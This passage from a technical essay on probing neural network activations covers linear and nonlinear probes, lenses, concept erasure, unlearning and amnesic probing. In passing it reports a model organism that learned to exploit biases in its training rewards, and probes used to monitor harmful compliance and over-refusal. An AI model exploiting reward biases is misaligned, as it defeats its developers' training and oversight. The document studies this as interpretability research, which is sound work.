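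A linear probe can also succeed in reading information that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including one with a single layer that played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks, but the network didn't use this information to choose its moves. Even in the full-size network, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in those positions, so it still used the board to some extent.

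### Onion representations

Othello-GPT's board became linearly readable with the right labels. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a case where no such simple relabeling is available. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to 9 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single list of activations, so the activations at the end of the sequence had to hold all of it.

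The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared and marked its position by size. If $e(i_j)$ is the direction for the token in position $j$, a simplified version of the code is

$$h = e(i_1) + \gamma\, e(i_2) + \gamma^2 e(i_3) + \dots$$

with $\gamma = 0.4$ in the paper's toy model. Suppose there is only one activation and each token is $+1$ or $-1$. Then three tokens give $h = x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.16x_3$, which has eight possible values:

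| $h$ | −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| $x_2$ | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| $x_3$ | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + |

A linear decoder can make one cut along this line, which is enough for $x_1$. But $x_2$ changes sign three times and $x_3$ seven times. A polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $k$ times, so reading the third token takes degree 7, and each further token roughly doubles the degree. A step-by-step procedure is much easier. The sign of $h$ gives $x_1$. After subtracting $x_1$, the sign of the remainder gives $x_2$, and after subtracting $0.4x_2$ as well, the sign of the new remainder gives $x_3$.

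The GRU does something similar. It outputs the first token, receives that token back as its next input, and removes it from the activations, which leaves the next token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. They built a probe that removes tokens in the same way and tested how well it and standard probes recover the sequence. The last column shows results for networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

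| Probe | 64 activations | 128 activations | 1,024 activations | 64 activations, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 31% | 99% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Onion | 97% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Arguments for nonlinear decoders usually favor MLPs, but here the MLP did almost as badly as the linear probe. The onion probe succeeded because its designers already had a good idea of how the network stored the sequence. They had noticed that the small network's gates, which control how much of each new token it stores, closed gradually as the sequence went on.

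The last column suggests why the network learned this code. Networks with the same task and the same number of activations stored the sequence in a nearly linear form when they couldn't peel it. The onion also needs only 30 directions, used at different sizes, while a separate direction for each combination of token and position would take 270. A standard probe has to read all the positions at once, which is harder than what the network has to do.

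Csordás and colleagues offer onions as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything as directions. The counterexample is sound but narrow. The smallest GRUs learned only the onion solution, while networks with 512 or more activations gave each position its own linear subspace. An onion also suits only tasks that need the contents in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suggest that similar codes might appear in large language models, which must also fit many features into comparatively few activations, but they didn't test this.

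### Circles and curves in language models

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no nonlinear representation of a causal variable is known in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable here is a quantity in the computation whose value affects what follows. Their nearest example is a set of circles.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. To find these circles, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. They grouped similar directions and looked for irreducible groups, meaning those that no rotation and shift can split into two parts that vary independently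 or never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle don't vary independently, because each limits the other, whereas latitude and longitude could. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

A linear probe can still read the day. Put day $k$ at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, so that its activations are $(\cos\theta_k, \sin\theta_k)$, and let the probe's score for day $j$ be

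$$\cos\theta_j \cos\theta_k + \sin\theta_j \sin\theta_k = \cos(\theta_k - \theta_j).$$

This is a weighted sum of the activations, and it's largest when $j = k$. Engels and colleagues therefore call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional space. The circles are nonlinear only in that no single direction gives the day.

Other questions about a circle can defeat a linear probe completely. If the months are evenly spaced and the label is whether a month is odd or even, the label changes 12 times on the way round. A polynomial of degree $\ell$ in the two coordinates changes sign at most $2\ell$ times on a circle, so this label takes degree 6. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested labels that alternate among $2N$ points on a circle, for $N$ from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree $N-1$ did no better than chance, while those of degree $N$ scored between 0.985 and 0.995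 on new points. (In a real model, the activations for months also differ in other directions, which a linear probe could use.)

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found more curves in Llama 3.1 8B (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They gave the model simple problems about days, months, letters and ages, averaged its activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with its output probabilities. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

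| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Interventions gave similar results. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved the activations along a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more likely than any sensible answer.

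In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-1B represents a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave the model long lists of random numbers from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions roughly matched it. The activations for different means lay on a visibly curved path. A linear probe that had to choose among nine means, from 300 to 700, was still 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the path, so no single direction measures the mean throughout. Setting the activations to the midpoint between those for 300 and 700 made the model predict numbers around 500 but with far too much spread. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

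These results are consistent with the statement by Geiger and colleagues, at least if a variable counts as linear when a linear change of coordinates is enough to isolate it. The days of the week meet that test because they lie in a flat space that a researcher can separate from the rest of the activations. The new work refutes the stronger idea that a variable's value is a position along one straight line. The random-number experiment comes closer to a counterexample, since the straight path changed the spread along with the mean. But comparing two paths doesn't show whether the mean and the spread have separate flat spaces.

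The curves matter even when a researcher is choosing between linear decoders. A probe with a separate row of weights for each value can succeed where a single weighted sum, trained to predict the value as a number, fits badly. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other shapes for which this could matter, such as spirals for the numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table.

### Which nonlinear families are principled

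If linear probes can be too strict, a researcher needs some reason to stop at one larger family and not another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* derives a reason from symmetry. Imagine two networks that give identical output scores for every input. Let $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ be their last activations and $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$ their output matrices, so that

$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

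If both networks have $d$ activations, the vectors $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, and both matrices have rank $d$, then $\Lambda_*$ has a left inverse. Multiplying both sides by it gives $h_*(x) = Mh(x)$ for some invertible matrix $M$. If the output step also has offsets, the activations can differ by a constant shift as well. An invertible matrix combined with a shift is called an affine change of coordinates.

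The two networks behave identically, so it would be odd if a test found knowledge in only one of them. A fair decoder family should therefore be stable under affine changes of coordinates, meaning that for every decoder it contains, it also contains the one that gives the same answers in the new coordinates. A stable family handles the earlier example of a network that stores a bit at a thousandth of the usual scale, because it contains a suitable decoder for either network.

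Stability alone allows very large families, such as all continuous functions. The paper therefore also requires the family to be shallow, which it defines as a finite-dimensional linear space. Every decoder's score is then a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions, and every such sum is allowed. The paper proves that if the scores are single numbers that depend continuously on the activations, the only nonzero families that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds the products of pairs of activations.

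With a single activation $x$, one can see why in three steps.

1. Shifting $x$ must turn each function into a weighted sum of the same finite list. Taking the derivative, which compares a function with a slightly shifted copy, must do so too. The functions therefore solve a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and the solutions are polynomials, exponentials, waves such as $\sin x$, and products of these.
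2. Rescaling $x$ must also stay within the family. If the family contained $e^x$, it would also have to contain $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list would be enough. The same argument rules out waves.
3. Only polynomials remain, and a family that contains one of degree $\ell$ contains all lower degrees. For example, shifting $x^2$ by 1 and subtracting the original leaves $2x + 1$.

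With several activations, changes of coordinates also mix them. A family with $x_1^2$ must contain $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, and therefore the product $x_1x_2$.

The theorem gives a stronger justification for full quadratic probes than for probes that use only a few hand-picked products. The paper reports a test with 64 activations in which a fitted full quadratic, converted to randomly chosen new coordinates, gave the same predictions to within rounding error. A probe that kept its original choice of 50 products after the change failed completely.

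But the theorem doesn't show that MLP probes are unprincipled. An MLP with 100 hidden units is stable under affine changes too, because its first layer can absorb them. It fails the other requirement, since the sum of two such MLPs generally needs 200 hidden units. There are other ways to limit a probe's power, and limiting the number of hidden units is one of them. In fact, the low-rank probes that the paper favors in its experiments don't form a linear space either. A rank-1 quadratic probe has the form

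$$(v_1^\top h + b_1)(v_2^\top h + b_2) + \text{a linear function of } h,$$

and adding two of these usually gives a quadratic of rank 2.

The theorem also does not specify the degree, and the number of weights grows rapidly with it. On the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe with one output has 4,097 weights and a full quadratic has about 8.4 million. By Cover's formula, if the points are in general position, the quadratic could fit half of all labelings of nearly 17 million examples. A full cubic would have about 11.5 billion weights, more than the language model itself. A rank-1 quadratic has only about 12,000. It would also suit Othello-GPT, where the color of a disc depends on the product of two facts that are each linearly readable.

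The main language experiment concerns grammatical agreement, meaning whether a subject and a verb are both singular or both plural. The researchers first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied each probe to both words. They then trained a second decoder on the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the words agree. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of the language model Pythia.

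| Pythia parameters | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic decoder includes the rank-1 version as a special case, but it did worse on new data. It scored at least 0.995 on the training data, so it had overfitted.

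The gain shows that a simple product can find agreement, but it isn't evidence that Pythia knows whether the words agree. Each subject came from a different sentence than the verb it was paired with, so the decoder couldn't simply recognize the sentence, and Pythia never processed the two words together. Pythia represented whether each word was singular or plural, and the decoder made the comparison. The quadratic decoder would therefore be a poor test of whether the network had computed agreement, because it can succeed when the network hasn't.

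Someone monitoring a network for bad responses can use whichever decoder works better, so it may not matter whether the network itself combined the decoder's inputs. The same paper defines a policy mismatch as either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, which is again an XOR. A rank-1 quadratic decoder given one score for the prompt's risk and one for refusal in the response reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear decoder.

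The symmetry argument is also weaker away from the last layer, as the paper acknowledges. It applies where everything that reads the activations does so linearly. Inside an MLP layer, after the ReLU, one can reorder the units or multiply each by a positive number and compensate in the next layer, but in general one can't mix them freely without changing what the network computes. Because there are fewer symmetries to respect, more decoder families qualify, including ones tied to particular units.

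### Claims of absence

The choice of decoder family matters most when someone claims that a network no longer holds some information. Linear concept erasure edits activations so that no linear decoder can predict a chosen property from them. For a yes-or-no property, it's enough to make the average activations the same in the "yes" and "no" groups. Any linear score $w^\top h + b$ then has the same average, $\bar{s}$, in both groups. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with $\bar{s}$ can't increase the average loss in either group. No linear decoder can therefore beat a constant guess, so the linear usable information is zero.

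This guarantee holds only against linear decoders. The two bits in the XOR example meet the condition without any editing, since their average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ whether they match or differ, yet a decoder that can multiply them recovers perfectly whether they match. The colors in Othello-GPT are close to a natural example. A linear probe for color had an accuracy of 75.0%, little more than the 73.5% available from the empty squares alone, while an MLP reached 98.7%.

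Erasure can be made stricter by requiring it to defeat polynomial probes. To defeat every probe of degree $\ell$, the two groups must have the same average for every product of up to $\ell$ activations. For quadratic probes, this means matching the variances and correlations as well as the averages. Higher-degree probes may still succeed. Odd and even months on a perfect circle, for example, match at every degree up to 5 but are perfectly separable at degree 6. An MLP can also miss information that another decoder recovers. In the onion networks with 64 activations that Csordás and colleagues probed, an MLP recovered 4% of sequences and the onion probe recovered 97%.

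How much this matters depends on where in the network the erasure happens. Linear erasure at the last layer ensures that no single output score predicts the property better than a constant. After erasure in the middle of the network, the next MLP layer might rebuild the property, as two ReLU units did with the XOR. A claim that erasure has removed knowledge from the network should therefore be tested with a decoder at least as capable as the remaining layers.

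Unlearning raises the same problem for a network's weights. Unlearning methods adjust the weights so that a model stops giving certain answers, for example about dangerous chemistry. Questioning the model afterward tests only whether its output reveals those answers. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions that nobody could guess better than chance, and its last step multiplies each answer by the same weight $g$. Setting $g$ to zero reduces its accuracy to 50%. But fine-tuning, a short period of further training, could restore $g$ using only a few of the questions, which would also bring back the answers to all the others.

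This gives a way to distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge:

1. Fine-tune the model on some of the facts that it's supposed to have lost.
2. Test it on other lost facts, which no one could infer from the first set.
3. Do the same with a model that never learned any of them.

The separate test set matters because fine-tuning teaches the model the facts it is trained on, just as a powerful probe can learn a task from its labels. If the first model does better than the comparison model on the test facts, its weights must still contain some information about them.

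Failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence, because more fine-tuning or different examples might still bring them back. Decoding the activations can't settle whether the network knows the facts on its own either, because a powerful enough decoder could supply the answers itself. A probe therefore needs to be tested on the same held-out facts and against the same comparison model.

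## The network's own later layers as the decoder

The probes in the previous sections, and the labels used to train them, came from outside the network. But a network already has a decoder for its activations in the layers that follow them. If those layers can't read a piece of information, it can't affect anything the network does, however easily an MLP can extract it. This is the best reason to define a network's knowledge by what its later layers can read. This definition also gives sensible answers in some hard cases. A network knows the topic of an encrypted prompt only if it can decrypt the prompt, and an onion representation counts as readable because the GRU can decode it, even where linear probes and MLPs fail.

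### Algorithmic knowledge

Logicians dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. By a standard definition, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's current state. Agents would then know every logical consequence of what they know, which is implausible. For example, someone who intercepts an encrypted message would know its contents.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, call this implicit knowledge and add a stricter kind. They divide an agent's state into an algorithm $A$ and local data $\ell$. The algorithm receives a statement $\varphi$ along with the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$ if

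$$A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{"Yes"}.$$

"No" means that the agent doesn't know $\varphi$, not that $\varphi$ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm couldn't tell. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message without the key knows its contents implicitly but not algorithmically.

To apply this to a network, we can treat the activations at some layer as the data, the later layers with their trained weights as the algorithm, and a question put to the network as the statement. Implicit knowledge then corresponds to what an unrestricted decoder finds. Two networks with the same activations at layer 10 could know different things if their later layers differ. In a human example from Halpern and colleagues, a novice and an expert at blackjack have the same information, but the expert has a better algorithm for using it.

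For any yes-or-no question, either the algorithm that always returns "Yes" or the one that always returns "No" is right, and anyone could run both. Halpern and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have an algorithm for the question unless it also knows which of the two to use, so they make the algorithm part of the agent's state. In probing, the researcher uses labels to choose one decoder from the family. By the algorithmic standard, then, the owner of Hewitt's unk box doesn't know the solutions until an outside label shows which word means true.

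Algorithmic knowledge needn't be true, since an algorithm can return "Yes" to anything. Halpern and colleagues therefore say that the definition alone describes belief. Such a belief counts as knowledge if the algorithm is sound, meaning it returns "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when the agent doesn't. Language models give some wrong answers, so a usable test has to allow some rate of error.

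### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have asked a related question, which is when an internal state represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from their work:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activations to get the property wrong.

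Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to mark the word as a noun, with everything else unchanged, should correct the error. The third criterion therefore allows representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

To test whether the later layers use information about a property, a researcher reduces that information and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a network might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring both close to 50%. If the network switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else.

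Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding treats probes as proxies for the later layers and requires the edit to work against every plausible proxy, but does not specify which probes are plausible. So although the later layers are the standard in principle, a researcher still has to choose a decoder family in practice. Geiger and colleagues adopt the same criteria within causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model describes what a network computes.

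*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, which makes claims about representation less general. A small example shows why the dependence on tasks matters. Let the activations hold two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and a third bit $c$ that is 1 if the prompt asks for $a$ and 0 if it asks for $b$. The network's last step outputs

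$$c\,a + (1-c)\,b.$$

Flipping $b$ flips the output on prompts whose answer is $b$, but has no effect on prompts whose answer is $a$. By the use criterion, the network represents $b$ in the first task but not in the second, although it stores $b$ in exactly the same way in both. This accurately describes how the network uses $b$, but it is an odd account of whether the network knows $b$.

### New weights in the network's own architecture

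A researcher who wants to use the later layers as the decoder can keep their trained weights, or keep only their architecture and train new weights. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) take the second approach, proposing that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component whose abilities it tests. The probe would be linear for the last layer of a typical network, and an attention head for the part of a transformer that combines information from different words.

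They asked how much an attention head could extract about a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and links one word to a root. From the activations $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words, a head computes a score $\alpha_{ij}$ and an attention weight $w_{ij}$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The attentional probe starts with random matrices $K$ and $Q$ and learns them from parsed sentences. To give a tree $t$ a probability, the probe multiplies the weights of all its links and divides by the total for all possible trees:

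$$q(t \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{(i,j)\in t'} w_{ij}}.$$

"Dogs bark" has only two possible trees, one with "bark" at the root and one with "dogs". If the weights multiply to 0.72 for the first and 0.08 for the second, the first gets a probability of $0.72/0.80 = 90\%$. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but a classical theorem gives their total weight without listing them.

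English sentences carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The table shows how much of it the probe extracted.

| Network | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The probe extracted far less from an untrained network, so most of what it extracted from the trained one was due to training. A more constrained probe, modeled on earlier work, used the same matrix for $K$ and $Q$ and recovered only about 23 bits. With one matrix, the score for "dogs" and "bark" is the same in both directions, and only the choice of root shows which word depends on which. A real attention head has separate matrices for $K$ and $Q$, so the constrained probe was too strict a test of what a head could extract.

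Pimentel and colleagues then put the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute into the same formula. None of the heads produced anything that closely resembled syntax trees, although a head with new weights could find the trees. This doesn't show that BERT ignores syntax, because several heads might each handle some kinds of link. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether the networks use the syntactic information.

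The retrained head therefore can't show that BERT knows syntax in the algorithmic sense. The right $K$ and $Q$ exist, just as the right one of the two trivial algorithms exists, but the researcher used parsed sentences to select $K$ and $Q$. The principle also depends on which component the researcher copies. If a researcher retrained the 11 layers that follow the first of BERT's 12 layers, those 11 could learn much of the parsing from the parsed sentences. The test would then be easiest to pass at the earliest layers, where the network has done the least processing. Retraining a single head avoids this problem, but it tests only what one step of the network could extract.

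### Lenses built on the output step

A decoder made from the network's own trained weights requires no labels. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the activations $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the network's final normalization and unembedding $W_U$ to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Two later lenses replace the skipped layers with a simple substitute.

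| Lens | Readout | Source of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$ | none |
| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$ | training to match the network's final output |
| Jacobian lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$ | average effect of small changes in $h_\ell$ on the last activations |

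The logit lens can fail because intermediate layers may use different directions from the last one. It fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the lens was only about 5% to 8% accurate in the middle layers, and one learned linear map per layer raised this to 30% to 36%. Information that the logit lens misses may therefore need only a linear map to convert it to the output format.

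The tuned lens learns that map, but it also learns a default prediction that doesn't depend on the activations. With $A_\ell$ set to zero, the offset $b_\ell$ alone can produce a fixed distribution close to the network's average output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions in early layers are mostly among the ten most frequent tokens, which later layers replace with more suitable ones. The paper interprets the frequent tokens as the network's first guesses, but they could also be the lens's default prediction when it can decode little from the activations.

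Training the lens to match the final output can also make it miss intermediate steps. If a model has to name the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal is, a middle layer might represent India, but training pushes the lens to report the final answer, New Delhi. Wes Gurnee and colleagues made this criticism when they introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The tuned lens tended to skip to the answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

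The Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with a linear approximation of their effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

where $h_L$ stands for the last activations and the average covers many prompts and positions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging separates a general tendency to produce a token from the effect of a particular context. Among the first results, the lens brought up "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit biases in its training rewards.

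In the network that outputs $a$ or $b$ on request, the derivative of the output with respect to $b$ is $1 - c$, which is 1 when the prompt asks for $b$ and 0 when it asks for $a$. If half of all prompts ask for $b$, its average over prompts is ½, so the lens registers $b$ even on a prompt that asks for $a$. This fits the advice in *Silent Alarm* (2026) to interpret the readout as content the model could put into words, not as a prediction of the next token.

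The average can also hide information that the later layers always use. Suppose they compute the XOR of two bits as $a + b - 2ab$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so it averages to zero. The same is true for $b$. The Jacobian lens would therefore detect neither bit, even though the output depends on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Gurnee and colleagues found the lens most informative in the middle of a network, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its readouts are noisy in early layers and merely repeat the output in the last layers.

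A network may also be able to produce an answer that no lens can find yet. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this in six language models using function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. To make a function vector, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task and subtracted the average on prompts with none. Adding the vector to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task.

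In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector raised accuracy above 10%, even though the correct answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 10% of the time at every layer. An MLP probe closed five of these 10 gaps, and no decoder that Nadaf tried closed the other five. In a further check, a simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps.

The lens readings came from prompts without the vector, so the activations may not have contained the answer. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, which suggests that the vector specifies the task and the later layers work out the answer. The vector plays the same role as the bit $c$ in the example. A failed lens reading is therefore weak evidence about what the network could produce with a different instruction. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out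 that a successful reading shows that the activations match the output format, but not that later layers use them.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether the later layers use a property, a researcher can remove it and let the network carry on. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
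2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measure how much accuracy falls.

Removing any directions can lower accuracy, so as a control they also removed the same number of random ones. In a second control, they gave the network the true labels for the removed property and retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property explains the drop.

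BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. It was this high because BERT could see the words that it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Linear probe | Word prediction without property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
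| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses them in earlier layers and no longer needs them at this point. They conclude that a high probe score doesn't show that later parts of the network use a property, and these two cases support that conclusion.

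Their more general claim, that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance, has weaker support. Across the six properties, they report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property. But always guessing the most common label scores 86% on named entities and 11% on dependency types. Subtracting that baseline from the probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation to about 0.77, though six properties are too few to establish either figure. The properties also fall in exactly the same order when ranked by damage as when ranked by the number of directions removed, which ranges from 738 for dependency types down to 22. BERT has only 768 activations for each word, so removing dependency types left very little information of any kind.

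The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the end-of-phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This effect is small, but there was none when BERT could see the words.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average activations and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

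| Method | Dependency type | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the newer methods, random removal did almost nothing, while targeted removal still did harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore give much better evidence that BERT uses these properties, but they also show that the original experiment greatly exaggerated how much BERT depends on them. With the newer methods, the loss for fine parts of speech falls from about 80 points to between 23 and 29.

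Amnesic probing can also miss a property that the network uses. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing information about the correct answer from the activations barely affected performance, even though the models must use that information to answer correctly. The paper suggests that the activations held redundant copies and the method removed too little.

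Harding explains why such failures are possible. The original method treats only linear probes as proxies for the later layers and stops when those probes fail, but nonlinear layers might still read what remains. It can also disturb other properties that share the same directions. Amnesic probing uses the trained later layers to measure the effect of a removal, but the choice of what to remove still depends on an outside decoder family. *Probing via Prompting* instead removes the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that are most essential for a given property. It found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions suffered, though those heads may also serve other functions.

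### Whether unused information counts

Hewitt gives a good reason for not requiring that the network itself use the information. People fine-tune networks for new purposes and build their intermediate activations into other systems, and they may never look at the original network's output. Someone who doesn't know how a network will be used has reason to study everything that is easy to extract from it. A test that counts only what affects the network's current output would miss most of what makes it valuable.

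Flint (2021) makes a similar argument outside neural networks. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* argues that defining knowledge by its effect on performance leaves some knowledge out. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart has planned for a right turn and the track suddenly bends left. The go-kart does worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, which by this definition shows that it had learned about the track. A go-kart that merely records sensor data and bumps along the walls does equally well in both cases, so by this definition it has not learned about the track. But suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The map never affected performance, yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge.

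On the other side, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires that a system's operations respond to what a state is about before the state counts as a representation. Building on this, the best answer to Hewitt is that the argument from adaptation shows that extractable information is worth measuring, but not that the original network knows it. If a fine-tuned network comes to use the information, its own layers become the decoder, and a researcher can test them. If another system reads the activations, the knowledge belongs to the two systems together. The map example also fits this answer. In a reply to Flint, Charlie Steiner suggests that we call the map knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to people nearby. A map in a cipher that nobody could read would be a much less convincing example of knowledge.

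But this answer is too strict if it requires the network to use the information on the current prompt. Algorithmic knowledge requires less, because the algorithm takes the statement as an input. An agent knows a statement if its algorithm would return "Yes" when given it, even if nobody ever asks. By this standard, the network that outputs $a$ or $b$ on request knows both bits all along, since it would output either one if asked, without any change to its weights.

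A researcher can run this test on a decoder-only transformer by giving it a passage and then adding different questions. Later text doesn't affect the activations at earlier positions, so the passage's activations are the same for every question. If the network couldn't have answered without the passage, a correct answer shows that the trained weights can get the answer from those activations. It doesn't show that the network had worked out the answer before the question was added, because the question's tokens can also attend to the passage's activations in the earliest layers, which contain little more than its words. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, since a model's answer can differ from what its internal states indicate.

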